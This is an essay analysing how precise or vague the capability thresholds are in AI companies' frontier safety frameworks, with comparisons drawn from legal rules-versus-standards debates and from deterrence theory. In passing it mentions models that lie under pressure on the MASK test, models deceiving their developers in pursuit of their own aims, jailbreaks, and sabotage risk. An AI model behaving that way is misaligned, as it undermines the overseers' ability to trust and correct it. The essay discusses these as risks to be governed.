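# Precise and deliberately ambiguous thresholds in AI companies' safety commitments

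## What a threshold commitment contains

A threshold commitment, or if-then commitment, is a promise to take a stated action if a stated condition is met. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have promised that if a model becomes able to do some dangerous thing, they will add safeguards, withhold the model or stop developing it. These promises appear in frontier safety frameworks, the companies' published policies for managing severe risks from their most capable models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, Google DeepMind followed in 2024, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds of their own. Some of these commitments name an exact condition and an exact action. Others leave one or both for the company to decide later,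 and people disagree about whether this weakens a promise or makes the company less likely to abandon it once keeping it becomes expensive.

### One commitment and its six parts

Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave a detailed example in a primer that the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2024. The danger in the example is a model that can stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise, and very few of them would want to use it to kill. A model with the same knowledge would give expert advice to anyone who could log in.

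Karnofsky proposed a "tripwire" that a model crosses if it can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer could then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. It would also have to guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could run without any safeguards) so well that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer unable to do both should neither deploy nor store the model, which probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

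A threshold commitment contains a trigger and a response. To work, it also needs a way to measure whether the model has reached the trigger, someone to decide, a list of exceptions and a procedure for changing the text. Any of these parts can be precise while the others are vague.

A threshold counts as precise if an informed outsider could apply it and get the same answer as the company. Karnofsky's trigger is about half precise by that measure. Footnotes define the "substantial chance" as more than 10 per cent and describe the malicious person as college-educated, with perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep expertise. "Catastrophically damaging" has no number, only a comparison with the toll of past pandemics.

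The 10 per cent figure cannot be measured directly, because nobody can run an experiment that asks novices to make and release a weapon. Developers use substitutes, from laboratory work on harmless organisms to written questions about biology. Companies can still set exact rules for testing. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic undertook to test its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and aimed for a sixfold safety buffer below the danger level. But it defined the trigger loosely, as a model that would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm".

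In its first framework, Google DeepMind named its critical capability levels and described a range of safeguards, but left the choice of which safeguards each level required to be made case by case.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what deployment may follow. The policy is much less definite about how good an assessment must be for them to call it adequate than about who decides.

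METR drafted an exception that would let a developer continue past the threshold if rivals were moving ahead with comparably dangerous models and the developer had "exhausted other avenues" for reducing the risk. How many avenues it must try is not specified. The exception's disclosure duty is clearer, since the developer must tell its employees, its board and the authorities explicitly that its work is no longer safe.

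A threshold commitment also contains a procedure for changing it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, and the company publishes the new text no later than the day it takes effect. The steps are exact, but they don't limit what can change. Five new versions took effect between February and July 2026.

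Promises outside the frameworks are similarly uneven. When Anthropic held back its newest model in November 2026, CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quoted chief executive Dario Amodei as ready to extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The six-week length is precise, but only the company can judge whether the condition for extending it is met. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. The response is clear, but the trigger is a change in the company's own beliefs.

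A commitment binds a company about as much as its loosest part does. A company that defines its trigger precisely but can rewrite it at short notice has kept most of the freedom it seemed to give up, although critics can at least compare the new version with the old one.

### What "ambiguous" can mean

People use the word for at least four different conditions, and a cure for one does nothing for the others.

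Vague wording is the most familiar source of ambiguity. Anthropic's current trigger for known weapons is a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, but the phrase doesn't specify how much help is significant. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples of both a precise and a vague threshold. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Google pledged in 2018 that where it saw a material risk of harm, it would proceed only if the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks", a threshold the paper calls very vague.

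Other phrases have two or more distinct readings, each fairly clear. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls that people read ASL-3, the level of protection Anthropic required for models with dangerous weapons knowledge, in different ways. Some took the security standard to mean that even a sophisticated engineer with authorised access must be unable to steal the weights. Others thought the standard did not cover such insiders. These readings differ in kind rather than degree, and a security team would build different things depending on which was right.

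Discretion is the power to decide, when the time comes, whether a model has met the trigger or what the response will be. A company can reserve this power in clear language, as Google DeepMind did with its safeguards.

Finally, a limit may be secret. A company could choose a maximum score on a weapons-capability test and not disclose it, perhaps so that its engineers cannot tune a model to score just below it. The limit can bind employees who know it like any other, but outsiders cannot distinguish it from having no limit.

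A company may leave its wording open because openness suits it, or because nobody yet knows enough to be precise. Anthropic gives the second reason. It says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. When it withdrew the sixfold buffer in October 2024, it said the science of evaluation was too immature to predict the right size with confidence. This explanation is credible, within limits. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, lists how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold among the open questions. Training compute is the easiest quantity to measure, but it is an imperfect guide to danger, so a precise trigger based on it might well be the wrong one.

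But a company that benefits from vague wording can also plead ignorance, and the text alone doesn't show whether the plea is sincere. The company's conduct over time gives some indication. Vagueness that comes from ignorance should shrink as knowledge grows, and a company that regrets it can name the evidence that would let it be more precise. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) suggests a way to do this. It quotes triggers from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that left "a lot of room for interpretation", and proposes pairing each trigger with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run. In one example, the model guides an amateur through the whole of a safe task that is as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. If the model did well, the developer would have no practical way left to rule out the dangerous capability,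 and should act as though there were a strong possibility that the model had it.

Anthropic's thresholds vary in precision. It now gives a worked figure for one trigger, AI progress at double the usual rate: if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means roughly 81-fold growth. It gives no such figure for "significantly help."

### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long argued over a similar choice between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, specifies in advance what is allowed. A standard, such as a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves that to whoever applies it, so a court decides afterwards what speed was reasonable.

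Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated the choice largely as a question of cost. A rule is usually more expensive to create, since lawmakers must work out its content in advance. A standard tends to cost more later, because people must work out what it requires before they act and an adjudicator must do so again afterwards. Rules are therefore the better choice when the same question comes up often, and standards when it comes up rarely or in a different form each time. Kaplow also argued that people who can easily find out how a rule applies to them are more likely to comply with it than with a standard whose content is decided after they act. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separated the question of when the content is decided from how detailed it is. For example, a company can set a crude limit today or promise an elaborate analysis later.

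Applied to AI, these considerations conflict. A developer crosses a major threshold only a few times, with a new kind of model each time, which favours standards. But strong safeguards take a long time to build, which favours rules, because a security team needs to know the requirement well before the model is ready. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* adds a consideration on each side. A regulator that waits can watch what firms do first and infer their compliance costs, so a standard can end up better fitted than a rule. However, firms may have guessed wrong and have to adjust, so standards are relatively more attractive when adjusting is cheap, which it is not for the security of model weights.

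A larger difference from the legal case is that, under a voluntary framework, the company that wrote the standard also applies it to itself. An adjudicator applies Kaplow's standard, so drivers do not decide whether their own speed was reasonable. Much of the appeal of standards in law depends on having someone with no stake in the answer decide what a standard requires, so the argument for them applies here only where a framework provides such a person.

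### Threats against others and promises about oneself

Much of the thinking about clear and unclear lines comes from deterrence, where a state declares a red line and says it will penalize an opponent for crossing it. The state is trying to restrain someone else, and if the opponent stays back, the state avoids the losses that carrying out the threat would bring. Doubt about where the line lies may even help by making a cautious opponent keep its distance.

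A company's promise about its own models is structured differently, because the company is both bound by the promise and responsible for judging whether the trigger has been reached. The trigger is a level of ability rather than a hostile act. The company's researchers are working towards that level, or will reach it as a by-product of making a better product, so ordinary commercial success brings it closer. Vagueness in such a promise mainly gives the company more discretion, since there is no opponent to deter.

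Promises of this kind are usually compared to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In an essay, Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its RSP, regrets that people came to see the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast". Odysseus's crew had orders to ignore him, whereas Anthropic could always revise its policy. Karnofsky still credits the policy with making Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak (trick into breaking their rules), because missing a public target would have been embarrassing. He also argues that a rigid commitment makes the wrong action harder later if the people who wrote it foresaw the future well, but makes the right action harder if they did not.

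This is testimony from an insider defending a change they had pushed for. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready in time. The 2026 rewrite dropped that as a unilateral promise. Still, the point about embarrassment deserves weight, because it means that a commitment can change a company's daily work and yet fail when obeying it would be ruinous.

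### Pressures, and how to tell whether a commitment withstood them

Revenue is the most obvious of the pressures. An unreleased model earns nothing, and the Carnegie Endowment primer warned that in the long run voluntary commitments should not be expected to stop companies racing towards large commercial opportunities. Competition adds to the pressure, and Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Governments can demand safeguards, but in Karnofsky's experience policymakers care enormously about whether a safety practice would slow the industry, and Amodei cites the danger of authoritarian states building AI first as a reason not to stop at all. Training runs under way, launch dates, and colleagues who would rather not hear that a model is too dangerous to sell also create momentum inside the company.

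As Koessler and colleagues point out, a threshold fixed in advance makes it harder for managers to talk themselves into accepting more risk when a decision is due. But it also gives them an incentive to produce artificially low risk estimates to stay under it.

A design has held if it passes four tests. One is that the company declares the trigger when its models reach it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expected from future models. This counts as a declaration, and arguably an early one, though Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

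The response must then follow as a result of the commitment. Anthropic's plan for that threshold includes security research, comprehensive logging of critical development work and systematic checks on its models' behaviour. It does not include holding back a release, which the company promises only in certain situations that depend on its rivals. Twenty days after the filing, Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The pause may well have reduced risk, but it is poor evidence that a threshold can force a company to pause, because Amodei presented the company's steps that month as voluntary.

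A company can also pass both of those tests by loosening the text before it becomes binding, so the wording has to stay at least as strict until then. In May 2025 Anthropic revised its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, and it activated its ASL-3 protections the same month. Anthropic said the dangers in question did not depend much on theft by the few employees capable of it. That may be right, but a sensible correction made so close to the deadline is hard for outsiders to tell from a retreat.

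The remaining test is whether outsiders can tell if a commitment has been kept. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) drew on material that the public could not see, and then issued an updated review that anticipated changes to the public report. Readers without that material have to rely on METR's judgement of the evidence, and METR needs Anthropic's permission to see it.

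## How AI companies word their thresholds today

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta all have frameworks in force, and all but OpenAI revised theirs in 2026. Meta announced the second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 8 April, according to the website CalcSnippets. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April. xAI (2026) put a new framework into effect on 30 June, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025. In a companion document on its legal duties, published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

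These documents have a common outline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies, including those of Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Most contain capability thresholds, protection for model weights, safeguards on deployment, conditions for halting, and provisions for testing, accountability and revision. Four of the five companies have since replaced the versions METR used. The new versions mostly follow the same outline, though the companies differ in how much of it they have filled in.

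### The biological weapons threshold

Biological weapons are the fairest basis for comparison because all five companies cover them. The table lists the threshold at which each company promises stronger protection against people with limited skills or resources. "Uplift" is the extra ability a model gives someone, and "red-teaming" means hiring or assigning people to attack the model's safeguards.

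| Company and date | Trigger | Evidence | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use potentially catastrophic weapons | Test results and other evidence, set out in a Risk Report every three to six months | Maintain or improve the existing ASL-3 protections | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
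| OpenAI, April 2025 | The model gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Evaluations and expert judgement | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, before release | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | The model gives actors with low to medium resources uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | "Early warning" evaluations, expert assessment and other information | Safeguards that bring the risk to "an acceptable level", a safety case and a recommended level of security | "The appropriate governance function" |
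| Meta, April 2026 | Deployment could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, such as a small, low-skilled group mastering complex biological work | Evaluations chosen for each model, red-teaming and uplift studies | Deploy only after safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower" | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |
| xAI, June 2026 | No stated level of capability; the risk must be "acceptable" | Benchmarks that xAI "may" use, red-teaming and other evidence | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable | No named officer |

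Four of these triggers describe a capability without giving a number. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each rely on a word of degree ("significantly", "meaningful", "substantially"). Google DeepMind uses the language of expected value, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, but its wording gives no figure for either. Suppose a trial showed that a model raised novices' success at a hard laboratory task from 10 to 20 per cent. Two experts could agree on every detail of the result and still disagree about whether it met any of the four triggers.

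The companies are more exact about what to compare a model with. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. Meta likewise asks whether an outcome would be possible without general-purpose AI. These fixed baselines matter because they include the help added by all the models released since. If a company compared each model only with the one before it, every release might add a little help without any of them adding a significant amount.

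Anthropic's separate threshold for novel weapons shows how precisely a company can define a threshold in words. The model must be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, and a footnote suggests "hundreds" as that number. The team using it has, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. The work runs from designing the agent to spreading it, and the result must be potentially as bad as COVID-19 or worse. An evaluator could plan a study around this description much more easily than around "significantly help", though the study would be difficult to run.

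Meta describes each of its scenarios in about a sentence and withholds the steps, saying it is still working out how to balance transparency with security. That is a fair reason not to publish steps for making a weapon. But because Meta builds its tests around these scenarios, part of its threshold is secret, and outsiders cannot tell how much of a scenario a model would have to help with for Meta to consider the help substantial.

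None of the five companies commits to a specific test and pass mark for this risk. Meta says it has no fixed set of evaluations. In October 2024, Anthropic gave up on specifying its tests in advance and began to require a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to go off before a model reaches a critical level. If one goes off, and the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, its response may include updating the alert threshold. This is sensible if the alert was too sensitive, but it also means the company can respond to an alert by changing what triggers it.

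Leaving open what evidence is required can also help a cautious company act sooner. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model called Astra. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of evaluations and expert assessments. A company whose commitment depended on a specific test score could have waited for the model to fail the test before announcing anything.

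### What the companies promise to do

The promised responses vary more than the triggers do. Anthropic offers the most concrete minimum, which is that its filters for dangerous conversations must be at least as robust as the first version of Constitutional Classifiers, its earlier filtering system. An outsider with access to both could compare them. Anthropic is less definite about what the protections must achieve. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects to meet that standard but says it cannot guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

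Google DeepMind recommends protecting model weights at what it calls Security Level 2+, which builds on a scale from the research organisation RAND and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced outsiders. But the company will also proceed if it "otherwise" assesses its security as adequate, for instance because it matches the protection on comparable models. Its requirements for safeguards on use are looser still, since it may wait until a model reaches the relevant capability level before choosing specific measures. For biological misuse, it requires these safeguards only before external deployment, so its own staff can use the model without them.

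*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on GreaterWrong, praises the clearer structure of the 2025 version but says its sections on safeguards barely indicate how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. A requirement to reduce a risk "sufficiently" lets the company decide how much is enough. The critique therefore concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That seems too harsh about the duty to have safeguards, but about right on how good they must be.

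Meta has removed the plainest sentence in version 1.1 of its framework, which said that if a model reached the critical threshold and the risk could not be mitigated, "we will stop development". In the matching sentence of version 2, Meta commits only to applying the measures in a table. Elsewhere in version 2, Meta says it will continue developing such a model only once it has completed its risk assessments and validated its safeguards. Meta could therefore still halt development, but that would now depend on its own view of its safeguards.

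In the same table, Meta promises heightened protection for model weights at the high threshold without qualification, but at the critical threshold, where theft would be worse, it promises to prevent theft only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". A company under commercial pressure would find the qualified promise easier to keep.

Meta has become clearer about who decides. The *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies, found decision-making authority unclear under Meta's earlier framework. Version 2 gives that authority to two named posts, though one passage lets either officer approve a deployment and another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. Google DeepMind refers only to "the appropriate governance function". The critique *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considered the update an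 improvement overall but called its new governance section thin. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals already pose.

A named decision-maker doesn't make a vague standard any clearer. It does tell employees, journalists and courts whom to ask.

### Automated AI research

The wording for automated AI research is more technical, and small choices in it have large effects. Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Google DeepMind's equivalent is a model that could take over all the work of "any team" of Google researchers who are trying to make AI more capable, at roughly similar cost. "Any team" could mean at least one team or every team. A model might be able to replace one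 team well before it could replace every team, so the choice of reading could affect when Google DeepMind's strictest security recommendation applies.

Both companies have an alternative trigger based on the pace of progress. Google DeepMind's applies when a model "has been used" to accelerate AI development and progress has sped up substantially as a result, so it can be met only after the acceleration is under way. Anthropic's applies if it observes "or expects" a doubling of the rate of progress, so the company could declare the threshold met in November 2026 based on forecasts.

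OpenAI's critical level for self-improvement also includes a figure. One way to reach it is for AI to produce a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months. An outsider could check part of this from release dates if everyone agreed on what counts as a generation.

Applying Anthropic's doubling threshold requires judgement, although it looks equally precise. Someone must estimate how fast AI would have progressed without much help from AI, find it "plausible" that automation explains a substantial part of the difference, and think even greater acceleration is likely. Since July 2026 Anthropic has also made clear that steady or slowing overall progress would not meet the threshold, even if it were dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. Anthropic has reworded the threshold twice since February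 and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Because the threshold is a doubling, a company can't count a 20 per cent speed-up as meeting it, and critics have something to calculate. But a real dispute would probably be about what caused the speed-up and what baseline to measure it against, and the number doesn't settle either question.

### xAI's two numbers

Until June 2026, xAI used numerical thresholds instead. In the framework it updated on 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) set two conditions for deploying a system. First, the model had to answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted questions in an internal biology and chemistry test, which xAI had developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and which also included harmless questions. Second, the model's dishonesty rate on MASK, a public test of honesty, had to be below one in two. xAI said it planned to add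 thresholds on other tests.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren et al., 2025) is designed to separate honesty from accuracy. The tester asks the model a question neutrally, asks it again while pressuring the model to lie, and compares the answers. A mistaken but honest model should give the same wrong answer both times, whereas a dishonest one changes its answer.

A limit of one in two is generous, since a model that lied in 49 per cent of these tests would have passed. The larger problem is that the test is only loosely connected to the danger it was used for. xAI listed the limit under loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct a model or shut it down. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* says that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". That is a little strong, because a model that readily lies is harder to oversee. But MASK tests whether a model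 lies when a prompt pushes it to, which is very different from deceiving its developers in pursuit of its own aim. A model could do well on MASK and still be capable of that kind of deception.

The limit on restricted questions was much more closely tied to the danger it was meant to prevent, but it measured how often the model refused, and a persistent user keeps asking after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting an answer, the chance of at least one answer in n attempts would be 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which passes one half at 14 attempts and reaches 90 per cent at 45. This calculation exaggerates the risk from simple repetition, because a model that refuses a question once will often refuse it again. But a clever attacker rephrases the question, and some answers are far more dangerous than others, and an average refusal rate over a set of questions doesn't show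 either of these things.

Outsiders also could not apply this limit themselves, because the questions were internal, so it was less precise than it looked. The honesty limit came closer to being precise because anyone could obtain MASK, but only if xAI used the same test as everyone else. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, reported results on "a modified version of the MASK dataset". The modification may have improved the test, but it also meant that "one in two" no longer referred to quite the same thing.

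In its December 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute credited xAI with setting quantitative thresholds, but found that they covered a narrow range of risks and that xAI had not specified how a breach would lead to mitigation. xAI had called its limits criteria for deployment, which suggests that it would not release a model that failed to meet them. It had not explained what would happen if a model already in use came to exceed them, or how it would fix and retest a model that failed.

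Six months later, xAI had removed both numbers and the list of named biology and cyber tests. Its current framework refers to acceptance criteria, risk tiers and thresholds without stating any of them, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The new framework does improve on the old one by treating harmful manipulation as a main area of risk and making an acceptable level of risk an explicit condition of release. Much of its vocabulary comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which may explain part of the change. xAI may still apply the old limits internally, but outsiders can no longer hold it to them.

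In the new text, xAI also lists four steps for dealing with a critical incident. It says it "may" revoke users' access, "may" shut the system down temporarily, and "may" carry out a review afterwards. It uses "will" only for the last step, which is to send the authorities an incident report where the law already requires one.

### Whether to leave the wording open

Companies have a serious case for open wording. Most of the risks they're writing about have not happened yet, a point the Frontier Model Forum makes in distinguishing these frameworks from ordinary risk management. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes its approach as "flexible and durable" because it sets out processes that can incorporate better tests and techniques as they mature. Threats also change, so a detailed list of filters from 2023 would cover little of the risk from agents that can carry out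 a cyberattack on their own.

Anthropic reviewed its first year under its 2023 policy and found several departures from the letter of the rules, including completing one round of evaluations three days late and replacing some outdated test tasks when the policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment first. It also concluded that the three-month schedule had pushed its teams to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones. In later versions, Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months and made its testing rules more general. It has since also stopped listing the controls it would need for future levels of capability, because it found such lists "overly rigid".

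But the same review is also good evidence for exact rules. In it, Anthropic reported that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that in one area it hadn't designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer it had promised. These shortfalls are more serious than a three-day delay, because a test that misses some of a model's abilities may wrongly clear it, though Anthropic judged that they posed minimal risk. It could report the missing buffer as a shortfall only because the old policy had specified a number. If the policy had only required it to test "adequately", it could have called the same tests adequate.

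Anthropic concedes that under its newer approach, one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and it would prefer third parties to judge the arguments of all developers. In February 2026 it admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for AI research required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It therefore decided to write reports on the risk of sabotage for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. This was a cautious way to handle a vague threshold, since it is easier to tell which of two models is more capable than whether a model has crossed the threshold.

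Other industries expect more from such promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines what the frameworks commit companies to do and scores them against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The comparison is demanding because aviation regulators can use records of millions of flights to set a tolerable failure rate, while nobody has a similar record for models that help people make weapons. Still, many of the rules those industries write in advance don't depend on such data. For example, a nuclear plant's operator can specify who may shut down a reactor without knowing the exact probability of an accident.

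Open wording is easier to justify for tests and safeguards than for what a company will do about its own findings. Immature science is a good reason not to fix a test score for biological uplift, because the wrong score could give false comfort, as xAI's limit on MASK might have done. Changing threats are a good reason not to prescribe particular filters. Neither reason explains why Meta dropped the words "we will stop development", or why xAI says only that it "may" shut down a system that it has found to be materially and unjustifiably increasing a risk. A company doesn't need better science to decide how it will act on its own conclusions. If it needs room to change its methods, it can still set a minimum, as Anthropic did when it promised filters at least as robust as its first ones.

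## How a known line and an uncertain line change behaviour near it

Once a company publishes an exact minimum, anyone can see how little the company has to do to comply. Writers on deterrence have argued about a similar problem since the 1960s. A state that announces exactly what it will fight over also shows its rivals how much they can take without a fight. If it leaves the line vague, a cautious rival may keep well back, but a bolder one may conclude that the state won't react.

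### Advancing in small steps

In "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling described a child whose parents forbid it to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with its feet in, then stands up, wades about and goes a little deeper. No single step seems worth a quarrel, and soon the parents are only asking the child to stay where they can see it.

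Strategists call this salami tactics. *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the name to the late 1940s and Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian Communist leader, who boasted of getting rivals to cut off ever larger parts of their own party like slices of sausage.

Schelling thought most commitments could be eroded gradually because nobody can define them in full detail. Every government will tolerate some intrusion without going to war, such as a few drunken soldiers straying over its border, and usually neither side knows exactly how much. A rival can find out by stopping a convoy or flying over a border in a way that it can later call a mistake. If nobody objects, it does the same on a larger scale, and in time it can claim a right to do so.

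The tactic works best on a continuous scale. Where there is a sharp break between a trivial act and a serious one, the rival has to do something conspicuous to go further, which gives the defender an obvious occasion to respond. In Schelling's example, a government can call its homeland inviolate only if everyone knows what counts as homeland, and a fringe of protectorates and half-independent territories encourages rivals to test each one. AI capabilities mostly lack sharp breaks. The fixed baselines that OpenAI and Google DeepMind use for biological uplift are a partial defence, because small increases measured from the same starting point add up.

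Schelling also saw some use in uncertainty. A defender that occasionally reacts harshly to something it might have let pass makes every loophole riskier to use, much as a few hidden booby traps can protect ground that is too expensive to fence. In an earlier book, *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling wrote of "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government may struggle to convince a rival that it would deliberately start a nuclear war over a small loss, but it can more easily convince the rival that a crisis might escalate beyond anyone's control, including its own. That risk keeps the rival at a distance. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy declared that any nuclear missile launched from Cuba would bring a full retaliatory response against the Soviet Union. In Schelling's view, even if Kennedy had promised restraint, one missile could still have set off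 a general war.

### Going round the line

Much of deterrence theory is about whether a threat is believable. In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, the political scientist Dan Altman (2015) asked what a rival can take even when the defender is willing to fight. He describes a crisis as a contest between a state that sets red lines and a challenger looking for ways to advance without openly attacking.

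The challenger's main tool is the fait accompli, in which it takes something limited without permission and bets that the victim will accept the loss rather than escalate. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, compares this to a thief who grabs a man's wallet and gambles that the man won't attack to get it back. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 is the usual example. According to the Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, Ukraine lost about 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and most of its navy, with only one Ukrainian casualty.

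Altman collected data on land grabs since 1918 and found that two-thirds of them targeted a grey area, either an island lying awkwardly between two states or a stretch of ambiguous border. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it on its own, because states are also more likely to quarrel over unclear borders in the first place. The island seizures are slightly stronger evidence, since only one of the 36 Altman counted, Argentina's seizure of the Falklands, provoked a war. The low value of many islands may explain the lack of war as much as their awkward position does, though.

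Salami slicing is less common than the term's fame suggests. There have been only a few cases since 1918 in which one state took territory from another in a series of seizures, as Germany did in the 1930s. A challenger that finds a gap usually takes what it can at once.

Four weaknesses make a red line easy to exploit. It may be imprecise, so nobody can say exactly where it runs. It may be hard to verify, so a rival can cross it without anyone being sure. It may be arbitrary, in that nothing important changes at the point where the state drew it, so a small violation looks too trivial to punish. Or it may be incomplete, which leaves the rival another way to get the same thing.

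Precise wording fixes imprecision but not the other three problems. xAI's former limit of a 50 per cent lying rate on an honesty test was precise enough, but nothing in particular changes when a model lies 51 per cent of the time rather than 49. Google DeepMind's rule on safeguards against biological misuse is fairly clear about when it applies, but it does not cover use by the company's own staff.

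Altman says that a clear declared policy "is no panacea" and often prefers a tripwire, such as the Western garrison in Cold War Berlin. A rival could not take the city without attacking those soldiers, so even a limited gain would have required a large and unmistakable act. But stationing troops as a tripwire can itself provoke the other side.

### A worked example

A simple model shows when uncertainty about a line helps the defender. A challenger chooses how far to advance, from 0 to 1, and its gain equals that distance. If it crosses the line, it also suffers a penalty, D.

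Suppose everyone knows that the line is at 0.7 and that D is 1. Stopping at the line yields 0.7, while going all the way yields 1 − 1 = 0, so the challenger takes everything the line allows and stops at 0.7.

Now suppose the challenger knows only that the line is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0.4 to 1. The average is still 0.7. An advance of up to 0.4 is safe. Beyond that, the chance of having crossed the line at x is (x − 0.4)/0.6, so the expected payoff is

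x − D(x − 0.4)/0.6.

Each further step of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the gain and one-sixth to the chance of a penalty. When D is 1, the step adds about 0.17 to the expected penalty, which is more than it adds to the gain. The challenger therefore stops at 0.4 when the line is uncertain, much further back than when it is known.

With a penalty of 0.5, the result reverses. The challenger still stops at a known line, because stopping there yields 0.7 and going all the way yields 0.5. Under uncertainty, each step of 0.1 adds only about 0.08 in expected penalty, so the challenger keeps going until it reaches 1. That yields 0.5, compared with the 0.4 it could have had safely.

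The amount of uncertainty also affects where the challenger stops. The table shows the stopping point when the line is known, when it lies in a narrow range around 0.7, and when it lies in the wide range.

| Penalty (D) | Line known to be 0.7 | Line between 0.6 and 0.8 | Line between 0.4 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.35 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

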